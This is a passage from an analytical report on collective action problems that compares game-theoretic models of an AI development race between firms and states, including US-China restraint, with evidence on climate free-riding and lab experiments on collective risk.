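Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, firms discount future profit at rate r = 3, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above safety. Per unit of initial profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and racing forever is worth 1/(2 + hazard). The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, the firms discount at 30 per cent a year, and a hazard of 0.8 is about 8 per cent a year.

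| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 26% | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 55% | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 70% | Pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. A hazard of 0.3 is below it, so pacing cannot last. A firm that starts level with its rival and then races is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns at least as much. It can therefore secure 0.435 whatever the other firm does, and it will not settle for 0.4 from pacing. Both firms prefer racing, so they are in a deadlock rather than a trap. The public may object to a 26 per cent chance of disaster, but the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm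 to everyone else.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 1.0. It comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing. If the leader slows from full speed to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 1.0, slowing is worthwhile even if the rival never slows in return, so the leader will not always race and the racing equilibrium breaks down.

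The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β. When both firms slow down, each also benefits because its rival takes less of its profit. A firm that slows down alone does not get this benefit. If rivals did not reduce each other's profits, the cutoffs would be the same and trust would not matter.

When the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing from that line would be worth the same. The cutoffs then work as before. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing, although patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant.

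### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Suppose the leader is exactly on the safety line and 0.1 units ahead. If it slows to pace safety while its rival races, the rival catches up in two years, still counting a unit of time as ten years. The value of those two safe years depends on what happens after the rival catches up.

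| Hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

*Values are for each unit of the leader's profit at the start.*

At a hazard of 0.8, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will pace once it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, gives a value of 0.3396 for a failed slowdown and 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is small, but after the failed slowdown the leader has lost its lead and the race resumes.

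In the models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fear of a shared catastrophe stops nobody from racing. The difference in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that each firm can make its caution depend on the other's, which gives each some influence over whether the disaster happens.

Even then, firms must start holding back in time. During a pause, existing AI systems remain dangerous and profits stop growing. By the model's formulas, at a hazard of 0.8, two equally advanced firms above the safety line will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about a year. If it takes longer, they do better to keep racing. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is just under two years. Fear of catastrophe is therefore much better at keeping cautious firms cautious than at stopping a race once safety has fallen far behind.

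### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the system. A firm that stops pacing can race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps for as long as both race.

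Pacing fails however short the lag is if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive lags only up to a limit. With the same numbers as before, the formula puts this limit at about ten months for a hazard of 0.6, three and a half years for 0.8 and six years for 0.9. These limits depend on the choice of ten years as the unit of time. If the same rates applied to a single year, the limit of three and a half years would fall to four months.

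Secrecy threatens pacing most when the danger is only just large enough to justify holding back, because a firm that secretly speeds up then has little to fear from the race it starts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from showing their internal progress to an outside evaluator, which would shorten the delay before secret progress is discovered.

In the middle range, pacing with a lag depends on a threat to race forever after any breach. Barrett's objection to such threats in climate treaties could apply here too, since two frightened firms might prefer to forgive a breach and go back to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that with even the shortest lag, two firms that start level can be stuck in a racing equilibrium, no matter how high the hazard is. If one slowed down, the danger would be just as great because the other would still be at the frontier. In the opening example,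 too, one actor was enough to cause the whole harm.

### The case for restraint between the United States and China

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published the next day, they add that governments can constrain the development and deployment of such systems in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

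If the danger is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, it is rational for each state to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Neither government can tell which will happen from its own interests alone, so it needs evidence of what the other is doing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the same point about confidence and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work between governments that distrust each other. "Trust" in a trust dilemma means only an expectation about what the other side will do, so a good inspection can supply it without goodwill.

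Neither government seems close to such a pact. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in September that the two countries were not ready to slow down, though they had plenty to discuss. Slowing down may also have dangers of its own. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, thinks the risk comes largely from the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are and may miscalculate. A slower race could prolong that period, unless the agreement that slowed it also let each side see what the other was doing.

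### Whose fear counts

All these models assume that both competitors believe a given numerical estimate of the danger, but real governments act on the risk they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is evidence of worry, but worried voters do not necessarily change what a government does in a race. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

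Small differences in belief about the risk can prevent a pause. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, equal states can agree to pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one government thinks that racing carries a 1 per cent risk instead of 15, but expects the same gain in speed from it, its threshold rises to about 38 times. That government might refuse to stop even if it agrees with its rival about how terrible extinction would be.

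The less worried competitor then sets the pace for both, as in the opening example. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a worried firm that is ahead can hold the frontier at the safety line only until its rival catches up.

Both models have two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium. A state that is 95 per cent sure its only rival will hold back may feel able to hold back too. If it has ten rivals, each 95 per cent likely to hold back and deciding independently, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 60 per cent.

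### The laggard's gamble

Fear of catastrophe may be less likely to restrain a competitor that is behind. Suppose C is 3, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both paused. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, the frontrunner does best to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, because the rise in its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent outweighs a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. Two evenly matched states with the same fear of catastrophe could agree to pause.

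Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the states are neck and neck, but their formulas show that this is true only of the frontrunner. The laggard's temptation grows as it falls further behind. Equal states can agree to pause if C is above 1.6, but if the frontrunner would win nine times in ten, the laggard will agree only if C is above 3.7. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers can then expect to get the technology at around the same time.

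This is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to build a commanding lead before negotiating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A credible threat would make refusing a deal less attractive to the laggard. Guaranteeing it a share of the benefits would also help, by reducing W, the amount a state loses by coming second. With W at 0.7, the laggard in this example would agree to pause once C was above 2.3.

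### Safety that may not keep up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and the results are sensitive to that speed. At a hazard of 0.8 and a safety speed of 0.5, pacing is possible but not guaranteed. If safety advanced at 0.8, the hazard cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only the pacing equilibrium would remain. If it advanced at 0.1, the cutoffs would rise to 0.9 and 1.8, and the firms would race, because pacing would mean giving up nearly all their growth. Funding safety research could therefore make firms more willing to slow down, as well as making each new model less dangerous.

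But safety research may need powerful models, as supporters of racing say. If so, slowing capabilities development would also slow safety research, and pacing would hurt the firms more than the theoretical model accounts for. Safety work that can continue on existing models would avoid this problem, so the amount of such work matters to both sides.

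## The view that the obstacle lies inside countries and companies

The models so far treat each country or company as a single actor with a single set of payoffs. But a carbon tax can benefit a country and still ruin its coal miners, and a race with China can endanger Americans while making money for an American AI company. Some critics therefore think that the multipolar trap is the wrong diagnosis. They argue that climate policy fails mainly because the people who would lose from it are powerful at home, and that talk of an AI race persists because some people profit from it.

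### Governments that act without waiting

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites to review the evidence that free riding shapes climate policy. They found the evidence weak for a theory with so much influence. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty was in place to deal with free riders. Consistent with this, Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden did so in 1991, a year before governments signed the first United Nations climate treaty.

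Aklin and Mildenberger also argue that even the more cautious versions of the free-rider theory predict much the same behaviour as a theory of distributive conflict, meaning a fight within a country over who pays and who benefits. If a parliament rejects a carbon tax after coal companies and drivers campaign against it, the country may be free riding on its neighbours, or those who would lose from the tax may have defeated its supporters. In the second case, a treaty that punishes free riders would not address the cause of the rejection.

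This argument also limits Aklin and Mildenberger's own case. If both theories fit the record equally well, the record is no more evidence for domestic conflict than for free riding.

### Who loses when emissions fall

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explain who the domestic opponents are and why they fight so hard. They define an asset broadly as any source of wealth, including a worker's labour. Climate-forcing assets, such as oil fields and cattle farms, speed up warming. Climate-vulnerable assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value because of it. Holders of each kind protect their own assets at the expense of the other group's.

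Assets also bring political power, because their owners can pay for lobbying and governments are reluctant to damage an important industry. Policy adopted now therefore affects who can influence policy later. If a government taxes coal, the mines lose value and their owners have less money to fight the next tax. If the owners block the tax, they keep their money and influence while warming keeps reducing the value of houses by the sea. Barrett's treaty model leaves out this effect because its costs and benefits stay fixed.

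Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" for conflicts in which a group could completely lose something of central importance. A ban on coal could leave a mine worthless, for example, whereas higher avocado prices lead people to buy something else. Their closest comparison is the abolition of slavery, which destroyed the value of what slave owners regarded as their property. Britain's Parliament compensated the owners, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. They think environmentalists have given too little attention to compensating the losers from climate policy.

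The theory fits the fossil fuel exporters described earlier, which are in a deadlock because they lose customers when other countries cut emissions. Saudi Arabia, for example, worked hard to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C warming limit. Something similar happens inside countries. American electric utilities have fought to stop homeowners with solar panels from selling power back to the grid, and the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

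The weaker half of the theory is its prediction that the owners of vulnerable assets will fight back. An article in E-IR, an international relations website, finds little evidence that they have ever decided a country's position. If they had, the low-lying Netherlands should be leading the world on climate policy, but it has been fairly tepid.

Jessica Green, one of the three scholars, has since written *Existential Politics*, which adds a third group, the owners of green assets such as solar and electric car factories. They may make better opponents for the oil industry than groups that only fear future losses, because they already have profits to defend. In an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled, Green said that climate diplomacy had focused on counting tonnes of carbon when it should have confronted the fossil fuel industry. Her main example is the carbon offset, in which a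 company pays for a project elsewhere and claims credit for the emissions that the project supposedly avoided. The buyer, the seller and the firms that check the project all want the claimed cuts to be accepted, so none of them has much reason to insist that the cuts are real.

Green wants climate policy to focus on moving money rather than counting tonnes of emissions. About 60 countries have begun to adopt a minimum tax on corporations, and she argues that it would weaken fossil fuel companies even if governments spent none of the revenue on the climate. She also wants countries to leave or rewrite treaties that let foreign investors sue them over climate laws, which a government can do alone. The minimum tax is a less convincing example of escaping the collective action problem. Companies move their profits to wherever taxes are low, so the tax depends on states agreeing not to undercut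 one another.

### What free riding predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions that the theory of free riding does not make. Aklin and Mildenberger had assumed that states that free ride will match one another's policies and do nothing without a treaty. According to Kennard and Schnakenberg, standard models imply neither, so the tests are not evidence for or against free riding.

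In the earlier example of a country that bears $2 of the $100 damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide, any cut that costs less than $2 per tonne is worth making without a treaty. The country also doesn't have to watch its neighbours, because matching what others do is a strategy only for repeated games.

Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about this, but their defence makes the theory harder to test, because it now predicts a record of modest policies adopted without regard to other countries. Aklin and Mildenberger called their rejoinder *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), and their complaint is fair, since evidence that is merely consistent with free riding does not show that it happens.

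Comparing countries of different sizes gives a sharper test of the free-rider hypothesis. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) models countries that differ only in population, each with a government that cares only about its own people. Each government raises its carbon price, τ, until the cost of one more unit of cuts equals the benefit to its citizens. This gives τ = P × b′, where P is the population and b′ is each person's benefit from one more unit of cuts. Since everyone shares the same climate, b′ is the same everywhere, and the price should be proportional to population. If the United States and Sweden were otherwise alike, the American price should be about 32 times the Swedish one. But in 2020 Sweden's carbon tax was above $100 a tonne, and the United States had no national carbon price.

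One pair of countries proves little, so Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices around the world in 2020, allowing for differences such as income and expected climate damage. They found no sign that larger countries set higher prices. In a survey they cite, experts from the UN climate bodies named opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle to climate policy and rated free riding below most of the others.

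Other studies of size reach the opposite conclusion. Chen and Zeckhauser found that larger nations pledged much more before the Paris conference, in proportion to their incomes and past emissions. Houskeeper, in *Three Essays on the International Politics of Climate Change*, found that a state's costs and benefits, combined with its size, strongly predict its yearly emissions. A government can make a pledge without carrying it out, which is a reason to give more weight to carbon prices. But carbon prices leave out subsidies and regulations, which the United States has relied on. The evidence on size is mixed, and it counts less against the free-rider theory than carbon prices alone suggest.

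Governments' responses to one another are harder to reconcile with free riding. If each further cut in emissions is worth less once others have cut theirs, a free rider should cut less when others cut more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, studied the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries tended to pass more laws the year after other countries passed more.

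Melnick also looked at American presidential elections, which change what other governments expect the United States to do. After Joe Biden's victory in 2020, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, against an average of about 12 per cent. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 had no clear effect. Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another whether green investment pays. But states in a trust dilemma would behave the same way, because each would become more willing to act as it became more confident that the others would too. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest free-rider account, but it does not rule out a trap.

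Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026), in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, concluded nearly the opposite, that climate change is more likely to be a free-rider problem than a failure of trust. They based this on a model of the world as two blocs that learn from experience how to play a game, and tested which game best reproduces total carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. The prisoner's dilemma and chicken fitted well, while the stag hunt and harmony did not.

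That result deserves less weight than Melnick's. For most of those years hardly anyone knew that emissions were harmful, so their growth cannot show that governments were knowingly taking advantage of one another. Banihashemi and colleagues also tried only games in which both blocs prefer mutual restraint to mutual pollution. Their method therefore could not have detected the deadlock that Colgan and colleagues think some of the most important actors are in.

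### What would show either side to be wrong

| Situation | If states free ride | If domestic losers block policy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar countries of different sizes | Larger ones do more | Size makes little difference |
| A country with no fossil fuel industry to protect | It stops once further cuts cost more than they save it | It may go much further |
| A new government, with no change abroad | Policy changes little | Policy may change sharply |
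| Larger cuts abroad, with no change at home | Policy stays the same or weakens | Policy stays the same |
| An oil exporter watches others cut emissions | It is pleased | It objects |

The free-rider theory would be hard to defend if many countries made expensive cuts that mostly benefited foreigners. Sweden has about 0.13 per cent of the world's people, so if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, its share by population is about 13 cents. Its carbon tax is hundreds of times that. American policy is also hard to explain with the theory, because the United States left the Paris Agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and announced a second exit in 2025, while its share of the damage hardly changed.

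Aklin and Mildenberger would be wrong if governments that had defeated their fossil fuel lobbies still stopped cutting emissions once further cuts no longer benefited their own countries. They would also be wrong if the same government, facing the same interests at home, regularly changed its policy because of what other states did. Melnick's results are some evidence that governments do change policy in this way.

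Both obstacles can exist in one country. In the example above, a cut that costs $1 a tonne is worth making for the country's own sake, so if the government does not make it, domestic opposition is a likely reason. A cut that costs $40 a tonne is worth making for the world as a whole but not for the country alone, and defeating the coal lobby would not change that. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, traces mutual defection between states to costs within them. The costs of climate action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the action.

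Some domestic opposition also comes from competition between countries. Schmidt and colleagues list fear of losing industry to other countries among the alternatives to free riding. A government that keeps its carbon price low for this reason isn't taking advantage of its neighbours' cuts, but it may still be in a trap with them. The factories would be the prize, w, in the worked example near the start. Schmidt and colleagues suggest taxing imports from countries with weaker climate policies to address this problem, and trade sanctions or similar measures if the main problem is free riding.

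### Who gains from talk of an AI race

In AI, the critics see technology companies and investors as the likely obstacle. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race with China for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strongest versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and do not match how China describes its own AI development. According to the same passage, many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from investment and looser regulation.

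Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to artificial general intelligence was under way. As an example of how companies use the idea, they cite OpenAI's argument that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's prospects against China. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that talk of a race leads officials to skip the cost-benefit analysis they would do for any other technology. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

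The story may still be true. Arms manufacturers profit from warnings about foreign armies, but those warnings are sometimes accurate. Transformer accepts that some of the story's supporters sincerely believe it. China could also compete hard to sell AI and use it in its factories without trying to build superintelligence first, in which case each side would be right about a different race. Evidence of what Chinese laboratories are trying to build would be more useful for judging the story than evidence of who pays for lobbying in Washington.

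The answer matters because the passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also claims that the real race is mostly between companies based in the United States. On this account, the US government could bind all of those companies, and the American race continues only because it chooses not to, a choice that belief in a Chinese rival makes look prudent.

### How a false belief can start a real race

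Even people who think the AI race is a fiction worry about the effects of the story. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warns that the story of a race, like a race itself, is risky and makes precautions and cooperation less likely. Rendall and colleagues add that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

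Whether a false belief can create a race between states depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma each side would race anyway, so the belief does no extra harm. In harmony neither side would race even if it expected the other to. In a trust dilemma a false belief can create a race, as shown by the example from the start of the report, with a gain of 4, a prize of 6 and a loss of 12 from catastrophe.

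Suppose China does not want to dominate anyone and would gain nothing from taking the prize, but would lose 6 if the United States took it. If both hold back, each gets 0. If China holds back while the United States races, China gets −18, and if China races it gets −8 whatever the United States does. China will therefore hold back as long as it thinks the United States is more than 56 per cent likely to do the same. The United States has the original payoffs, so it needs to be 83 per cent sure that China will hold back.

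Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is as likely to race as not. They then value holding back at −9 and racing at −5, so they race. China sees this and races too, since −8 is better than −18. Both end up with −8 when they could have had 0, and the officials can point to China's programme as proof that they were right. Even without an actual American programme, speeches about winning could be enough to push China's confidence below 56 per cent.

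A race that starts from a mistaken belief may continue after the mistake is exposed, because by then both sides really are racing. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built a force to match. Both had other reasons to arm, so the false belief was at most part of the cause. A similar AI race would be easier to prevent than to stop, so the United States would do best to find out what China is doing before responding to it.

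### Slowdowns that protect the leaders

In 2026 some critics argued that companies that wanted to slow down were acting out of self-interest too. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow, a writer and critic of the technology industry, argues that a company that cannot make it hard for customers to leave can try to get rid of the competition instead. He thinks the big AI companies lose money on every new customer and lose more with each generation of models. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), he adds that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China, and that they might get both through warnings about superintelligence.

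The argument does not depend on Doctorow's view of the companies' finances. Suppose AI is completely safe, but each of two companies must spend 2 to stay in the race. A company that races alone takes customers worth 6 from its rival and ends up 4 better off. If both race, neither wins any customers from the other and each loses 2. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a pause, so this is a prisoner's dilemma even though the AI is safe. It would be a trap only for the companies, since their customers would get better AI sooner, and an agreement to stop would be an ordinary cartel.

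If AI is dangerous, the same agreement would also protect the public, and the companies would want it even more. The kind of slowdown a company asks for may be better evidence of its motive than the fact that it asks for one. A freeze on every company's progress preserves the leader's advantage, while a cap on how capable any model may be lets smaller companies catch up. Expensive licences favour large companies, whether or not the licences improve safety.

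AI companies are accused both of citing China to avoid rules and of citing danger to obtain them. The two accusations are consistent, though they seem to conflict, if the companies want rules that hold back their rivals more than themselves. Such companies would support limits on Chinese competitors and oppose costly copyright rules at home. Neither accusation would easily explain a leading company campaigning for a cap that it knew would let its competitors catch up.

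## Does known danger make people cooperate? Evidence from experiments

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that asks for a slowdown fears its product or its competitors, because they cannot see its payoffs. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs themselves, so they can tell everyone exactly how large a danger is, change one thing at a time and see whether people hold back.

### The collective-risk game

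The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then sees what the others paid. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability that differs between versions of the game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated the riskiest version, notes that money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

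Milinski's team had ten groups play at each of three levels of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each player keeps, if all pay €20 | Each player can expect, if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Greater danger produced more cooperation, but the groups in the three rows did not have equal reason to cooperate. At a 10 per cent risk, the players are better off letting the fund fail, so they are in a deadlock and their failure to cooperate needs no explanation. At 50 per cent, a player who cares only about the average result has no reason to prefer that the fund succeeds or fails. Only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk had much to gain from cooperating, and half of them still failed.

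Those groups were in a trust dilemma. If the other five players have paid €100 between them, a player who adds the last €20 keeps €20, while one who adds nothing can expect only €4. If the others have paid nothing, no single player can reach the target, so paying is a waste of money. The groups that failed at this level missed the target by only a little, which looks more like bad coordination than a general refusal to pay. Their members lost everything they had paid in and had a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest.

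### Rich players, poor players and promises

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran the game with 240 students and a 50 per cent risk, and added two features. Some groups had both rich and poor members, and in some groups players could announce after the third and seventh rounds what they intended to pay. These announcements were not binding.

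A computer made everyone's payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups it paid €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so three poor players entered the fourth round with €28 and three rich players with €40. If everybody then paid €2 a round, a rich player would end with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player could expect €14 either way. The poor therefore had a financial reason to help only if the rich paid more than the poor did.

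| | Equal groups that succeeded | Unequal groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. The benefit of announcements has somewhat better support because it appears in both columns, but isn't firmly established either.

In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich members paid an average of €3.17 in the first round that players controlled, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor members of the successful groups had each paid about €20, including the computer's payments. In the failed groups, the poor had paid €18.17 and the rich €12.83. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. Early generosity may have encouraged others to contribute,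 or the successful groups may simply have had more generous members.

Talking seems to influence mainly people who are already willing to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that messages helped cooperative players keep investing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

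All these players knew that €120 would save them. Barrett, whose treaty model predicts that most states will stay out of a demanding agreement, has argued that knowing the threshold turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, because each actor's contribution can decide whether everyone is saved. If actors don't know exactly where the threshold is, one contribution only shifts the odds slightly, and each actor again does better by free riding.

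*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether known danger makes people cooperate, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip gave each player in the group 5 cents, which stood for the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. A 10-cent chip therefore returned only 5 cents to its buyer but 50 cents to the group as a whole, which makes this part of the game a prisoner's dilemma.

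The researchers then added a catastrophe in which every player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Suppose nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6, or save the €6 and lose €15.75 (the €15 plus 75 cents in smaller benefits). Buying is clearly better, so the players are in a trust dilemma and need only be confident that the others will do their part.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely, then once the group has bought 100, another €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the ordinary benefit, and so loses 80 cents overall. The ten players together gain €1 after paying for the chip. They are therefore back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the average threshold and the loss from a catastrophe are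 the same as before.

Before choosing how many chips to buy, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and the other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten of these 20 groups did not know whether the loss would be €10, €20 or something in between, and all ten succeeded. When the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe, and 16 had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

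Players facing an uncertain threshold did not promise less. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged an average of about 16 chips each but bought about eight. Their pledges were mostly attempts to get others to buy.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, an expensive chip, which costs €1, lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. Its buyer therefore gets back 15/R + 0.05 euros on average, which covers the price only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

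| Threshold | What the last €1 chip returns to its buyer | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None avoided it, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

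*The return assumes that everyone else buys an equal share of the safe total.*

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and seem to come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is in the middle three rows. That evidence is still impressive because the theory predicted where behaviour would change, and the change came between ranges of 10 and 20 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that climate science can narrow the range enough. They cite a study that put the threshold for the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Their formula is more hopeful than their experiments, because the range that players can tolerate grows with the loss. With a range of 100 chips, a loss of €95 would make the expensive chips worth buying. The students began with only €31, so nobody has tested this. Fudenberg and Koh's hazard cutoffs for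 AI companies similarly depend on how the danger compares with what a company gives up by holding back. A government that expected a catastrophe to destroy the country might therefore hold back despite wide uncertainty, if it had to give up little enough to do so.

### Adding a rival and a prize

In none of these games does a player win at another's expense. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) think a race to dominate a field of AI is different because the winner gains a large advantage. They also expect the risk to fall more on individual developers and users than on everyone together. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such a race with people recruited online, 340 of whom completed it.

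The participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie gave each player 50. Unsafe also paid slightly more in every round. However, the winner could lose all their points from the race in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

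The level of danger made little difference to how players chose. Leaving out the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had planned to compare 60 with 90 per cent, and found no difference. They added the 10 per cent version later. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

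The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe every round gets 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win outright. With the maximum risk at 90 per cent, that single choice carries only a 10 per cent risk, and the player can expect about 99 points. With the maximum at 60 per cent, the player can expect about 103. Raising the maximum therefore hardly reduces the temptation to choose Unsafe once. But if both players choose Unsafe every round, each can expect 27 points with the maximum at 60 per cent and only 7 with it at 90 per cent.

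The rival's last choice seemed to matter more. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was much smaller in the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and chance could explain the result.

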